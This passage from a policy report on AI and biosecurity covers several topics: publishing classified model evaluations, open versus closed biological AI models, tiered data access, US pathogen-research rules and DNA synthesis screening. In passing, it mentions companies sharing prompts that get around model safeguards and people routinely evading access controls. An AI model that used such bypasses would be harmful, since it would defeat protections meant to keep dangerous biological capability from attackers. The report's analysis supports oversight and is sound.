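| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full description of the threat, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results |
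| The developer and others directly responsible for reducing the risk | Specific weaknesses, training data and private question sets |

Experts disagree about how much to publish on the methods testers use to get the best performance from a model. The Forum would keep most of this information within trusted networks, whereas McCaslin and colleagues want public reports to describe the methods. The Forum would also keep the detailed methods of uplift studies out of public reports. Yet it helped pay for the 2025 laboratory trial, whose researchers published enough about their methods for readers to judge the trial's weaknesses.

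Some experts the Forum consulted want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and less when they find that it has one. This makes sense for any single report, since a claim of safety needs evidence and a finding of danger is sensitive. Over time, though, readers would learn that a short report meant a dangerous model. Developers could avoid this by publishing the same basic facts about every model.

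Third parties can keep question sets hidden from the public and rival developers. But SecureBio licenses its tests to AI companies, so even private questions may reach the developer whose model they are meant to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model had achieved a certain score while keeping the model's parameters and training data secret. The proof would not show whether the test itself was any good.

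People have to judge whether a classified test's methods support its conclusion. Outside scientists with security clearances could examine the test and publish a short statement of their judgement. They should be free to disagree in public, and should not depend on the agency or the developer for their next contract.

Legislators can check the government as well. Biden's memorandum required yearly summaries for the president, including whether the testing methods were adequate, but its testing section required none for Congress. Tucker proposes detailed reports to the congressional intelligence committees, which could also hold closed hearings. The CIA's bomb project suggests that this can work. According to Zanders and colleagues, the project became more controversial after White House officials and the committees were briefed, and the CIA did not ask for more money. Tucker warns that secret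 oversight can still fail if senior officials act in bad faith.

AI companies also share information among themselves through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying capabilities, including those relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged such information, including collections of prompts that get around safeguards, and that the Forum plans a trial with outside companies. This helps companies learn from each other's mistakes, but it doesn't make them answerable to the public, and the Forum does not disclose how much its members have shared about biology.

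### If a model passes a classified test

Suppose government testers conclude, after a classified evaluation, that a new model would not give an attacker meaningful help with a biological weapon. Some audiences could learn more about the evaluation than others, and each would have its own reasons to doubt the conclusion.

| Audience | What the government could tell them | What they would need in order to trust it |
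|---|---|---|
| The public | Model version, whether safeguards were on, number of tasks, expert scores, the threshold and the overall result | A statement from independent cleared reviewers, and evidence that the government also announces bad results |
| The developer | Results by type of task, and any weaknesses, in a form it can lawfully receive | Enough detail to reproduce a problem, and a way to dispute a finding |
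| An ally | Detailed methods, assumptions about attackers and some of the test items | A chance to run part of the test itself |
| A rival state | The overall result, and the programme's existence, purpose and limits | Its own test of the model, and some evidence that the programme is defensive |

The public's trust would depend heavily on what happened to models that failed. If the government announced only passes, people, including anyone looking for a dangerous model, would reasonably assume that a model it hadn't announced had failed. Publishing yearly totals of passes and failures, without naming the models that failed, would reduce this problem, though it would work better with dozens of models than with three.

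The developer would need to know how narrowly its model had passed and what might change the result. A model that passes as a chatbot may no longer pass once the company connects it to specialised biological tools. NNSA's work with Anthropic shows that government specialists can write usable advice that is not too secret to share with a company.

An ally with its own specialists is best placed to check the result. The American and British institutes ran separate tests on the same models in 2024. A second team reaching the same answer by its own methods is more convincing than a shared report. Close allies might still withhold threat information from each other if it would reveal an intelligence source.

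A rival would probably assume that the testers had been lenient with an American company, or that the company had given them a weaker model than the one it sells. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests running released models on secure hardware that checks whether they are the ones the testers examined, but says it is unclear how hard it would be to cheat on existing chips. Even if the check worked, the testers might not have found everything the model could do. A rival could avoid relying on them by testing the released model itself, which would be easy if the weights were open. It would learn about the model this way, but not about what else the American laboratory was doing.

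## Should biological AI models and their data be open?

Most biological AI models would be of little use to an attacker, and there are good reasons to keep them open. The case for limiting access is strongest for a small number of advanced design tools and for new data on which genetic changes make a virus more dangerous. Researchers disagree about how many tools and how much data fall into these groups, and about how much protection limits would give.

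### How developers release their models

University groups built much of the field of biological AI, and they usually publish a model's code and trained parameters so that others can check and extend their work. They train their models on public databases that thousands of laboratories have contributed to. In May 2024, many scientists protested when Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, without its code. Six months later, the company released the code and let academics apply for the parameters.

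Developers now release models in several ways. The examples in the table come from Teran, the Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* (2026) and *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper that introduces an open model for studying viruses.

| What outsiders get | Example | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, code and training data | Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA sequences | None after release |
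| Parameters of a version trained on filtered data | ESM3-open, which works with proteins | None after release |
| A web service | AlphaFold 3's server, which refuses some viral proteins | It can block requests and close accounts |
| Nothing | The latest models from the drug-design companies Isomorphic Labs and Nabla | Full control |

Some commercial developers are becoming less open. Isomorphic Labs attributes much of the improvement in its latest system to data and methods it keeps private, and Teran expects private datasets to widen the gap between open and closed models. A closed model is harder to misuse, but governments and outside scientists know less about what it can do.

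### How many tools are open, and how many have safeguards

The most systematic survey is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools by searching the scientific literature and asking experts for suggestions. They narrowed these to 367 that might be among the most advanced, and then to 57. Those 57 covered eight kinds of work, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. The team rated each one on how relevant its abilities were to misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the ratings into one score.

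RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "red", meaning that they called for action, and 15 "amber". The other 29 needed no immediate action. The 13 red tools, eight of which were fully open source, are the source of the often-quoted figure that 23% have high potential for misuse. That figure does not apply to biological tools in general, because the team chose the 57 for being advanced. The red tools make up about 1% of the 1,131 on the original list, but the tools outside the 57 were never scored.

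The index counts availability towards a tool's risk score, so an open tool presumably scores higher than an identical closed one. That makes sense in a measure of risk, but it makes the index poor evidence that dangerous tools are especially likely to be open.

Outsiders cannot check the ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalists it assessed. Keeping the names secret makes misuse harder, but it prevents scientists from disputing a rating they think is wrong. The list also goes out of date quickly, since most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will assess new tools as they emerge, publish summaries and give governments the details. Developers will be able to rate their own tools with an online calculator,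 but RAND says these ratings will not amount to a safety certificate.

A separate survey, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that only 3% of 375 biological tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. Many of the others may not need them, since a tool that predicts crop yields, for example, has little potential for misuse. In a later and larger database, covered in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, about half the models design proteins or drug-like molecules, and a smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens. The pathogen models matter more for biosecurity, so a survey of safeguards would be more informative if it reported on such groups separately.

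### Reasons to keep models open

Open release lets other scientists repeat a result and build on it. The Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit that led the work on Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA, presents the model as an example of what open science can achieve. Within about a year, outside researchers had used it to study genetic risk for Alzheimer's disease, tried it on DNA from farm animals and compared it with rival models. One group made a compact version, which needs about 500 times less time and memory, to study how DNA folds. Most biologists could probably do their work through a web service, where a developer could block misuse. But a service would have given the group that built the compact version much less access to the model, and results become hard to repeat if the owner changes the model or shuts it down.

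Supporters of openness also argue that it helps poorer institutions, which cannot afford to train such models. But a laboratory with little money may find a free web service easier to use than running a model as large as Evo 2, whose largest version has 40 billion parameters. An open model does give such a laboratory independence, because nobody can deny it access for being unknown or in the wrong country. Some people who want strict controls take this concern seriously. *Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, a position paper that compares the most capable tools to goods under export control, proposes an international reserve to ensure fair access during health emergencies.

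Openness also lets outside scientists find flaws that a model's makers missed. They could test Evo 2's safety precautions independently, for example, because anyone could download the model. Malicious users get the same access. A developer could instead invite testers in before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their general-purpose models, but the developer would then choose the testers.

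Open models may also help people defend against disease. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threats. Critics can reply that vaccine developers are mostly identifiable professionals, so a vetting system could give them access. This is persuasive in ordinary times but less so at the start of an outbreak. In January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genome of a new coronavirus online, and companies on other continents began designing vaccines within days. A system that took weeks to approve each user would have delayed them.

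The most important argument for policy is that the present risk is too low to justify restrictions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review whose contributors include staff of the AI developer Cohere, found that much of the research on this risk was speculative or used weak methods. It concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time seemed to pose an immediate risk. *AI Biorisk*, a sceptical essay, argues that people who want to regulate AI models often fail to explain how AI would make it so much easier for untrained people to create weapons. *AI and Biorisk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a digital design does no harm until someone makes it, so there are other points at which to intervene.

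The 2024 review was reassuring partly because there was little to review. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) noted that nobody had yet published an independent biosecurity assessment of a biological AI model. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported a September 2026 survey of more than 100 security specialists, in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. But that figure combines a judgement about the present with a forecast, and it covers all kinds of AI, not just biological models.

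Sceptics still have technical evidence for their view. Teran reports that biological models continue to struggle with cases unlike their training data, especially with predicting the effects of viral mutations. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026), which advises researchers on policing their own work, says the size of the risk "remain[s] contested".

### Reasons for limits

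Zakaria stresses that a developer cannot recall an open tool, and people downloaded versions of Evo 2 more than 100,000 times from one website in about a year. One reply is that being unable to recall a model matters only if the model is dangerous, and that delaying release also does permanent harm if patients die waiting for a treatment. But a model's danger depends partly on what people later combine it with, so a tool that is harmless when published in 2026 could become dangerous when used with the AI agents of 2028.

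Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Closed models are not perfectly secure either. In April 2026 Anthropic shared its Claude Mythos Preview only with vetted partners, and Teran mentions reports of unauthorised access within days of the announcement. Even so, a company that discovers a break-in can close the account and check the records of what the intruder did, whereas the developer of an open model would probably never find out about misuse.

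Those two arguments would apply to any AI model, but a third is specific to biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a narrow subset of data gives biological models most of their dangerous abilities, so governments could restrict that subset and leave nearly everything else open. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) supports part of this reasoning. Scientists do not know the rules of much of biology well enough to program them, so developers have to train models on large datasets. Good data are also expensive to produce, whereas anyone can rent computing power.

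The main doubt is whether models need dangerous data to gain dangerous abilities. All living things are related, so a model may learn something about one organism from data on another. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, warns that restricting data on viruses might achieve little if a model can get the same ability from data on distantly related organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already predict how well viruses function without the experimental data they consider most sensitive, using genetic sequences alone. They say their scheme would need revision if models turn out to generalise well from such data. Researchers could investigate this by comparing models trained with and without particular datasets, and a few developers have done something similar for their own reasons.

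### What Evo 2's makers left out

Evo 2's makers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from every major branch of life. For safety reasons, they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants. The model was then worse at predictions about human viruses, and when testers tried to make it generate proteins from harmful viruses, the results were "effectively random", according to the Arc Institute. The makers of ESM3 saw a similar drop in performance on viruses after filtering their data.

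These results show that excluding data from training affects what a model can do when it is released. Later research, including *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that this protection may not last and that filtering data is not enough by itself.

Leaving data out also makes Evo 2 less useful to the many people who study human viruses in order to stop them. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a model trained on viral data, cites biosafety concerns as one reason that general biological models have been of limited use in virology.

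Each team also judges for itself how risky its model is. *Protein Set Transformer* describes an openly released model trained on viruses and judges the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the data infect humans. That reasoning may well be right, but the team was assessing its own model, as Evo 2's makers were, and the two teams had no common standard to apply. One team's precautions achieve little if another team publishes a similar model without them.

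### The viruses that AI designed

In August 2026, *Science* published work by a Stanford team that used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. As a precaution, the team worked only with viruses that cannot infect people and used models whose training data excluded viruses that can. The Arc Institute, which took part, reports that the designed viruses had no effect on unrelated bacteria. It considers accidental harm to human cells highly unlikely, but says that more capable models will need further safety work.

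The debate that followed focused more on who should check future experiments than on this one. Earlier that year, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues had called for controls on the most sensitive data. Bettelheim and Owens report their warning that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments, which other fields of life science would not tolerate. Tom Inglesby, a co-author of the paper and director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios that the public needs to know that someone reviews the most powerful models for national security risks. Other experts see promise in specialised systems that do one kind of research and cannot act on their own.

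The team put a draft of the paper online in September 2025, and scientists discussed it for almost a year before the journal published it. Evo 2 was public for about a year before *Nature* published the paper describing it. Journal review would therefore have come far too late to influence either release. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) proposes evaluating a model during an embargo, after its developers have finished it and before anyone else can have it. The evaluators would also consider how much additional data might improve the model. An embargo of a few weeks would do little harm to science, but it needs evaluators who are ready to start and a decision about what happens if they find a problem.

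### Graded security for data

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data after a 2025 conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, the meeting where scientists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues have turned the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels, which the table describes in general terms.

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
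|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Data on dangerous traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse | Screening in advance |

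At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. Medical researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments do not handle large AI training runs. They want Congress to pay for one that does, so that small laboratories can take part.

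The scheme covers only new data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would classify a project before collecting any data. A committee would check their classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientists could appeal its decision. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadline and the appeal because US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer, and their decisions are difficult to appeal. The rules would also apply to private companies, unlike much existing oversight, which is a condition of government funding. During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

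That exception is necessary, but it would be hard to get right. The data most useful to vaccine developers in an outbreak are often the data that would most worry a biosecurity official, and nobody can restrict them again once people have copied them. Someone would also have to declare the exception within days, before it is clear how serious the outbreak is.

If the scheme kept the data needed to make a model dangerous under control, developers would have less reason to keep their models closed. Biologists would give up some openness in a small amount of data to keep most models open. The scheme fails if other countries don't join, because data cross borders easily. It would also be less effective against governments and large companies, which can produce their own data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily judge a model trained on data they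 are not allowed to see.

The people who propose such limits are less independent of one another than they seem. Two of the scientists who proposed the data levels, Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, also worked on Evo 2, and Allison Berke of RAND helped write both the data levels and RAND's later plan for biological tools. Several contributors to the data levels had grants from Open Philanthropy, which has a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks, though they report that no funder influenced the work. On the other side, Cohere sells AI models and would gain from lighter rules.

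### Promises and managed access

Protein designers first tried to regulate themselves. In 2024 more than 100 people, many of them academics who develop biological models, pledged to evaluate AI systems for significant safety and security concerns before release, and to work together on how to do so. Pannu and colleagues, two of whom signed, describe the pressure on academics to publish and the lack of standard safety measures. Two years later, the warning in *Science* about models released without basic assessments suggests that the pledge had not changed normal practice, although those models' developers may never have signed it.

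In January 2026 Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello set out a framework for managed access to the tools themselves. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Its main principle, as summarised in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), is that access should become stricter as a tool's risk rises. Developers would therefore need agreed risk levels and a reliable way to verify that users are legitimate. In *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, NTI invites them to work out good practice for both.

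Teran describes companies that already manage access by offering biological design through a website, so customers get the results but not the model. These companies have staff who can check customers and a commercial reason to keep their models private. A small university group has neither, and would probably find it easier to publish its model or share it with nobody than to vet users. Managed access for academic tools may therefore depend on a shared service that vets users for many groups.

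Vetting also has limits. Checking someone's employer would stop an impostor but not a real scientist whose government wants a weapon. The five cases of possible weapons-related work that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 included researchers who wanted help making dangerous viruses more harmful or more contagious, which scientists sometimes do to prepare for pandemics. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic says that intent is hard to determine and that people linked to hostile states routinely get around its access controls.

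### Computing power or capability?

Any system of limits needs a rule for which models it covers. Biden's 2023 order used computing power. Its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts.

Evo 2 shows how the thresholds work. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each parameter and each unit of data, so the largest version took roughly

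6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Training Evo 2 took about 20 times the computing power set as the threshold in Biden's order, but only about a fifth of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and a fiftieth of California's. A version trained on the excluded viruses would have used almost the same computing power, so the order's threshold would have treated the two versions alike, even though excluding those viruses was the developers' main safety decision.

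Computing power is also a weaker guide to ability in biology than in language. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the gains from larger biological models as modest or inconsistent, probably because good data are scarce. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models use about ten times as much computing power as the leading specialised models. Yet Teran reports that purpose-built tools still beat large general ones on specific tasks. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological AI tools may be riskier than chatbots and will probably need their own policy.

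A capability threshold would depend on what a model can do, whatever its size. Pannu and colleagues would look for abilities that make it much easier to cause a pandemic or similar widespread harm, whether through misuse or by accident. This requires testing, but tests for biological models are less developed than tests for chatbots, and most developers of biological models are too small to run a demanding evaluation. A sensible compromise would be to use facts that are easy to establish, such as a model's purpose, training data and computing power, to decide which models need testing, and then use the test results to decide what happens to them.

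### RAND's "if-then" plan

In 2025, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended basing policy on what AI models can do. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) contrasts this approach with blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Officials would watch for particular datasets and abilities, and when one appeared, they would use it to decide what to look for next.

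RAND published a fuller version on 8 December 2026. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) link specific hazardous capabilities of biological tools to thresholds, and each threshold to policy responses, and recommend steps policymakers can take now to prepare. They argue that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to particular technical advances, and that existing rules cannot respond to a new capability in near real time.

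As a hypothetical example, a government might announce that if independent testers find that a tool can reliably do a certain hazardous design task, public funders will pay for similar tools only under managed access. Developers would know the rule in advance, and nobody would face a restriction until a tool could do the task. This could appeal to both camps. People who think the risk is low should expect few thresholds to be crossed, while people who expect rapid progress would not have to start a political argument after each advance. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, also wants clear triggers for action before a crisis, and considers voluntary safeguards insufficient.

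The weakness of an "if-then" rule is that open release is permanent. If testers discover a month after a tool is published that it has crossed a threshold, the response can apply only to later tools. The rule would therefore work best if tools were tested before release, or if thresholds were low enough to give some warning. It also needs an institution with the authority to announce that a tool has crossed a threshold, and the United States has not given any agency that job for biological tools.

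### When agents use the tools

Many biological tools that anyone can legally download are hard to use, which has kept most people away from them. A user may have to choose among dozens of tools, prepare the data correctly, write code and interpret the output. AI agents are making this work easier. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could manage the first steps of working with such tools, which could reduce the expertise users need. The paper did not establish that agents can complete a dangerous design, and it recommends testing for that directly.

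The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that an AI agent combined with biological tools may have abilities that neither shows when tested separately. A general-purpose model could fall below its developer's threshold, and a protein-design tool below a different one, while an agent using both could do what those thresholds were meant to prevent. Separate rules for the two kinds of model would miss this. Companies are deliberately combining them. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a biology model offered to vetted users, can connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to Teran.

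AI agents also weaken some of the proposed limits. Keeping a tool's parameters private protects less now that agents can rebuild much of a tool from the published paper, as they did in SecureBio's tests. To restrict a capability, a developer might also have to leave details out of the paper, which would hinder replication far more than withholding the parameters does. The Frontier Model Forum says protections built into a single biological tool are unlikely to be enough when an agent is operating it. It recommends safeguards at several points, including the agent, the tool and DNA suppliers.

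But agents also give companies a new way to detect misuse. If someone asks a company's agent to run an open biological tool, the company can see which tools the agent calls and what code it writes, and can stop the work. The Forum is recommending a role for its own members, which include the companies that sell such agents, though the role would cost them money. How long this advantage lasts depends on how far open-weight general-purpose models trail closed ones in biology. If the gap is only a few months, as it is in hacking, people will soon be able to run a comparable agent on their own computers, where no company can monitor it.

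## What rules cover sensitive research done with AI tools?

In the United States, few rules apply to biological or chemical research done entirely on a computer. A federal policy of July 2026 ended government funding for the most dangerous experiments on viruses and other organisms, but scientists may still use federal money to train AI models that design such organisms. Journals decide for themselves what to publish. The strongest check applies when someone orders the DNA needed to turn a design into physical material, but the screening policy of November 2026 binds only people who take federal research money and the suppliers who sell to them.

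### What the 2024 memorandum asked for

Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, covered publication as well as testing. It gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, until 22 April 2025 to try to convene research institutions and scientific publishers. They were to develop voluntary standards for publishing computational models, datasets and methods in biology and chemistry that people could misuse. The White House science office (OSTP) and two other White House bodies had until 17 April 2026 to write guidance on the benefits and risks of in silico research, which is done on computers rather than in a laboratory.

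Neither NSF nor the White House seems to have published anything in response to the memorandum before President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in mid-November, reviews federal measures in this area and mentions no publishing standards or in silico guidance. NSF may have held a meeting without announcing it, since the memorandum required NSF only to "seek to" convene one. The guidance is less likely to have been written, because it was supposed to draw on a 2024 policy on risky research that Trump had ordered replaced almost a year before the guidance was due.

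### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy covered two kinds of federally funded experiment: work on dangerous organisms or toxins that others could misuse, and work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. It did not require review of computational research. It encouraged institutions to watch for and assess models that could directly help someone design a dangerous organism, but nobody would lose funding for ignoring this advice.

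The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that make an organism more dangerous) and gave OSTP 120 days to replace the policy. That deadline passed in September. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Reason (2025) that the lack of a policy was "very disappointing".

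The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the research aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful, weakening a vaccine's protection or recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, it could seriously harm society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or damaging farming. Earlier policies relied largely on lists of organisms, but this one applies to any organism that can cause harm.

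If a project only might produce one of the seven outcomes, an agency can still fund it after a new independent body has reviewed it. The policy also bans funding for any life-science research in "countries of concern", or by institutions or people of concern working outside the United States.

These rules bind scientists and institutions that receive federal life-science money, and the agencies that provide it. A funded institution must check all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report risky private projects to its main funding agency every year. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. A laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring the advice may count against it if it applies for funding later. Extending the ban to everyone would take new legislation,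 according to a footnote in the policy.

### Why the ban mostly exempts computational work

A university team could use a federal grant to train a model that designs new viruses, and could run it as often as it liked. The policy would apply only if the team proposed to make one of the viruses and the result might meet the definition. The Stanford team whose AI-designed viruses infect only bacteria would have had to consider whether the policy applied. Its viruses seem to count as "biological agents", because that term includes anything that can cause disease in a "living organism". The ban probably would not cover them, since it is hard to see how they could seriously harm society.

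Federal funding rules restrict purely computational research only by who does it and where. They allow funding for a pathogen-design model built in Boston but not for a harmless crop model built in a country of concern.

The policy places no duties on AI developers as such. Instead, OSTP will convene officials from several agencies to follow developments involving both AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this group as an oversight body. That may overstate its role, since the policy sets no deadline for convening the group and gives it no power over any project.

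There is a good case for applying the rules only to physical work, since a design does no harm until someone makes it. A ban on computation would also stop vaccine developers from using the same methods. Institutions have long reviewed laboratory experiments but have very little experience reviewing models.

But this approach works best when the same people design something and build it. If a federally funded team publishes a capable model, a privately funded or foreign laboratory can download it and do the experiment, and the funding ban would not apply to either laboratory. Controls on the most sensitive training data, such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, would handle this case better, but the institutions they would need don't exist yet.

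### Protecting what researchers learn

The policy does more to protect knowledge gained from laboratory work. Scientists whose project needs independent review must submit a plan for reducing its risks. The plan can include strong cybersecurity, limits on who may enter the laboratory, controls on sharing technology, and a warning to a journal before the scientists submit a manuscript. An institutional committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan, and committee members may have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

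The policy's provisions for journals are only suggestions. Publishers "should consider" setting up procedures for papers on this kind of research, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took. The policy gives agencies no general power to block publication of a paper, though an agency can attach conditions about sensitive information to a grant.

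All these safeguards depend on a project's laboratory work. A team that does only computation has no reason to write a plan, even if its results would be just as useful to an attacker.

### Too vague to follow?

The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight of pathogen research but objects to this version. ASM (2026) says that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the difference between banned research and "potential" dangerous research is ambiguous.

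Research falls under the policy's ban if it has a "substantial risk" of producing a listed outcome. It counts as having the potential to do so if experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no figures or worked examples to show where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk. It also lets agencies fund potentially dangerous research after a review, but defines the required risk plan as "not a plan" for allowing such research. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out another inconsistency. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions with potentially dangerous projects, while another requires one at any institution with federal life-science funding.

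Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, is uneasy about the policy, saying it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

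Officials deny this. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, states in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy is "not intended to impede" basic or applied research, or its publication. The HHS announcement adds that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests can continue. Bhattacharya (2026), the NIH director, promises in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that NIH will work closely with researchers to put the policy into practice.

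An assurance about intent doesn't protect a scientist who misjudges a borderline experiment, so cautious universities may avoid such experiments altogether. There is already some evidence of a wider effect. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that the government paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concern a single treatable disease that spreads slowly. The pause on potentially dangerous research lasts until the agencies have set up the review body, due by 18 October 2026, and issued detailed guidance, due by 17 November. That guidance matters more than the assurances because agencies have to use it to define the standards that universities will apply.

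### How one journal handled a sensitive paper

In 2003, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals announced they might ask authors to change a paper, or refuse to publish it, if the potential harm outweighed the benefit. Editors have mostly had to interpret this standard themselves. Computational papers are difficult to handle because other scientists usually expect to receive the data and code.

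A Microsoft-led project, published in *Science* in October 2025, shows one way to handle sensitive findings. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that AI protein-design tools exposed a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. They treated this like a software security flaw. Before publishing, they privately told government officials, suppliers and the makers of the screening software, and worked with them on improvements. By the time the paper appeared, several software makers had released updates that caught far more of the problem sequences, though not all.

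*Science* printed the main findings, while the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants for access must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Reviewers consider each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely. Restrictions can be lifted when material is no longer sensitive, and the archive can pass to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for such a hazard.

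Researchers with a good reason can check the Microsoft work, and the public knows the weakness existed. This is better for other scientists than what happened in 2022, when Urbina and colleagues withheld the molecules from their drug-discovery experiment. But one of the paper's authors worked for IBBIS, which decides on access, so IBBIS is not wholly independent of the study.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. A few companies could fix the problem, most of the people who needed the details were easy to identify, and Microsoft could afford to pay. The work still took about two years from start to publication. Few university groups could do the same. Such a group could have used the standards that NSF was supposed to develop with publishers to learn when to restrict its material and who would look after it. Without them, each team has to negotiate its own arrangement.

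### Screening DNA orders

The weakness mattered because synthesis screening is the main check between a computer design and physical material. Suppliers of made-to-order DNA and RNA screen each order and the customer who placed it. This works the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it can still stop someone after a model's own safeguards have failed. But the screening software has to recognise the sequence as dangerous, and the Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that AI could design sequences that current tools would miss.

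DNA synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised a virus and private groups began looking for ways to prevent misuse. In April 2024, Biden's science office introduced a rule that recipients of federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed a new screening framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

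Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace that framework. The new version came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe how it differs from the old one.

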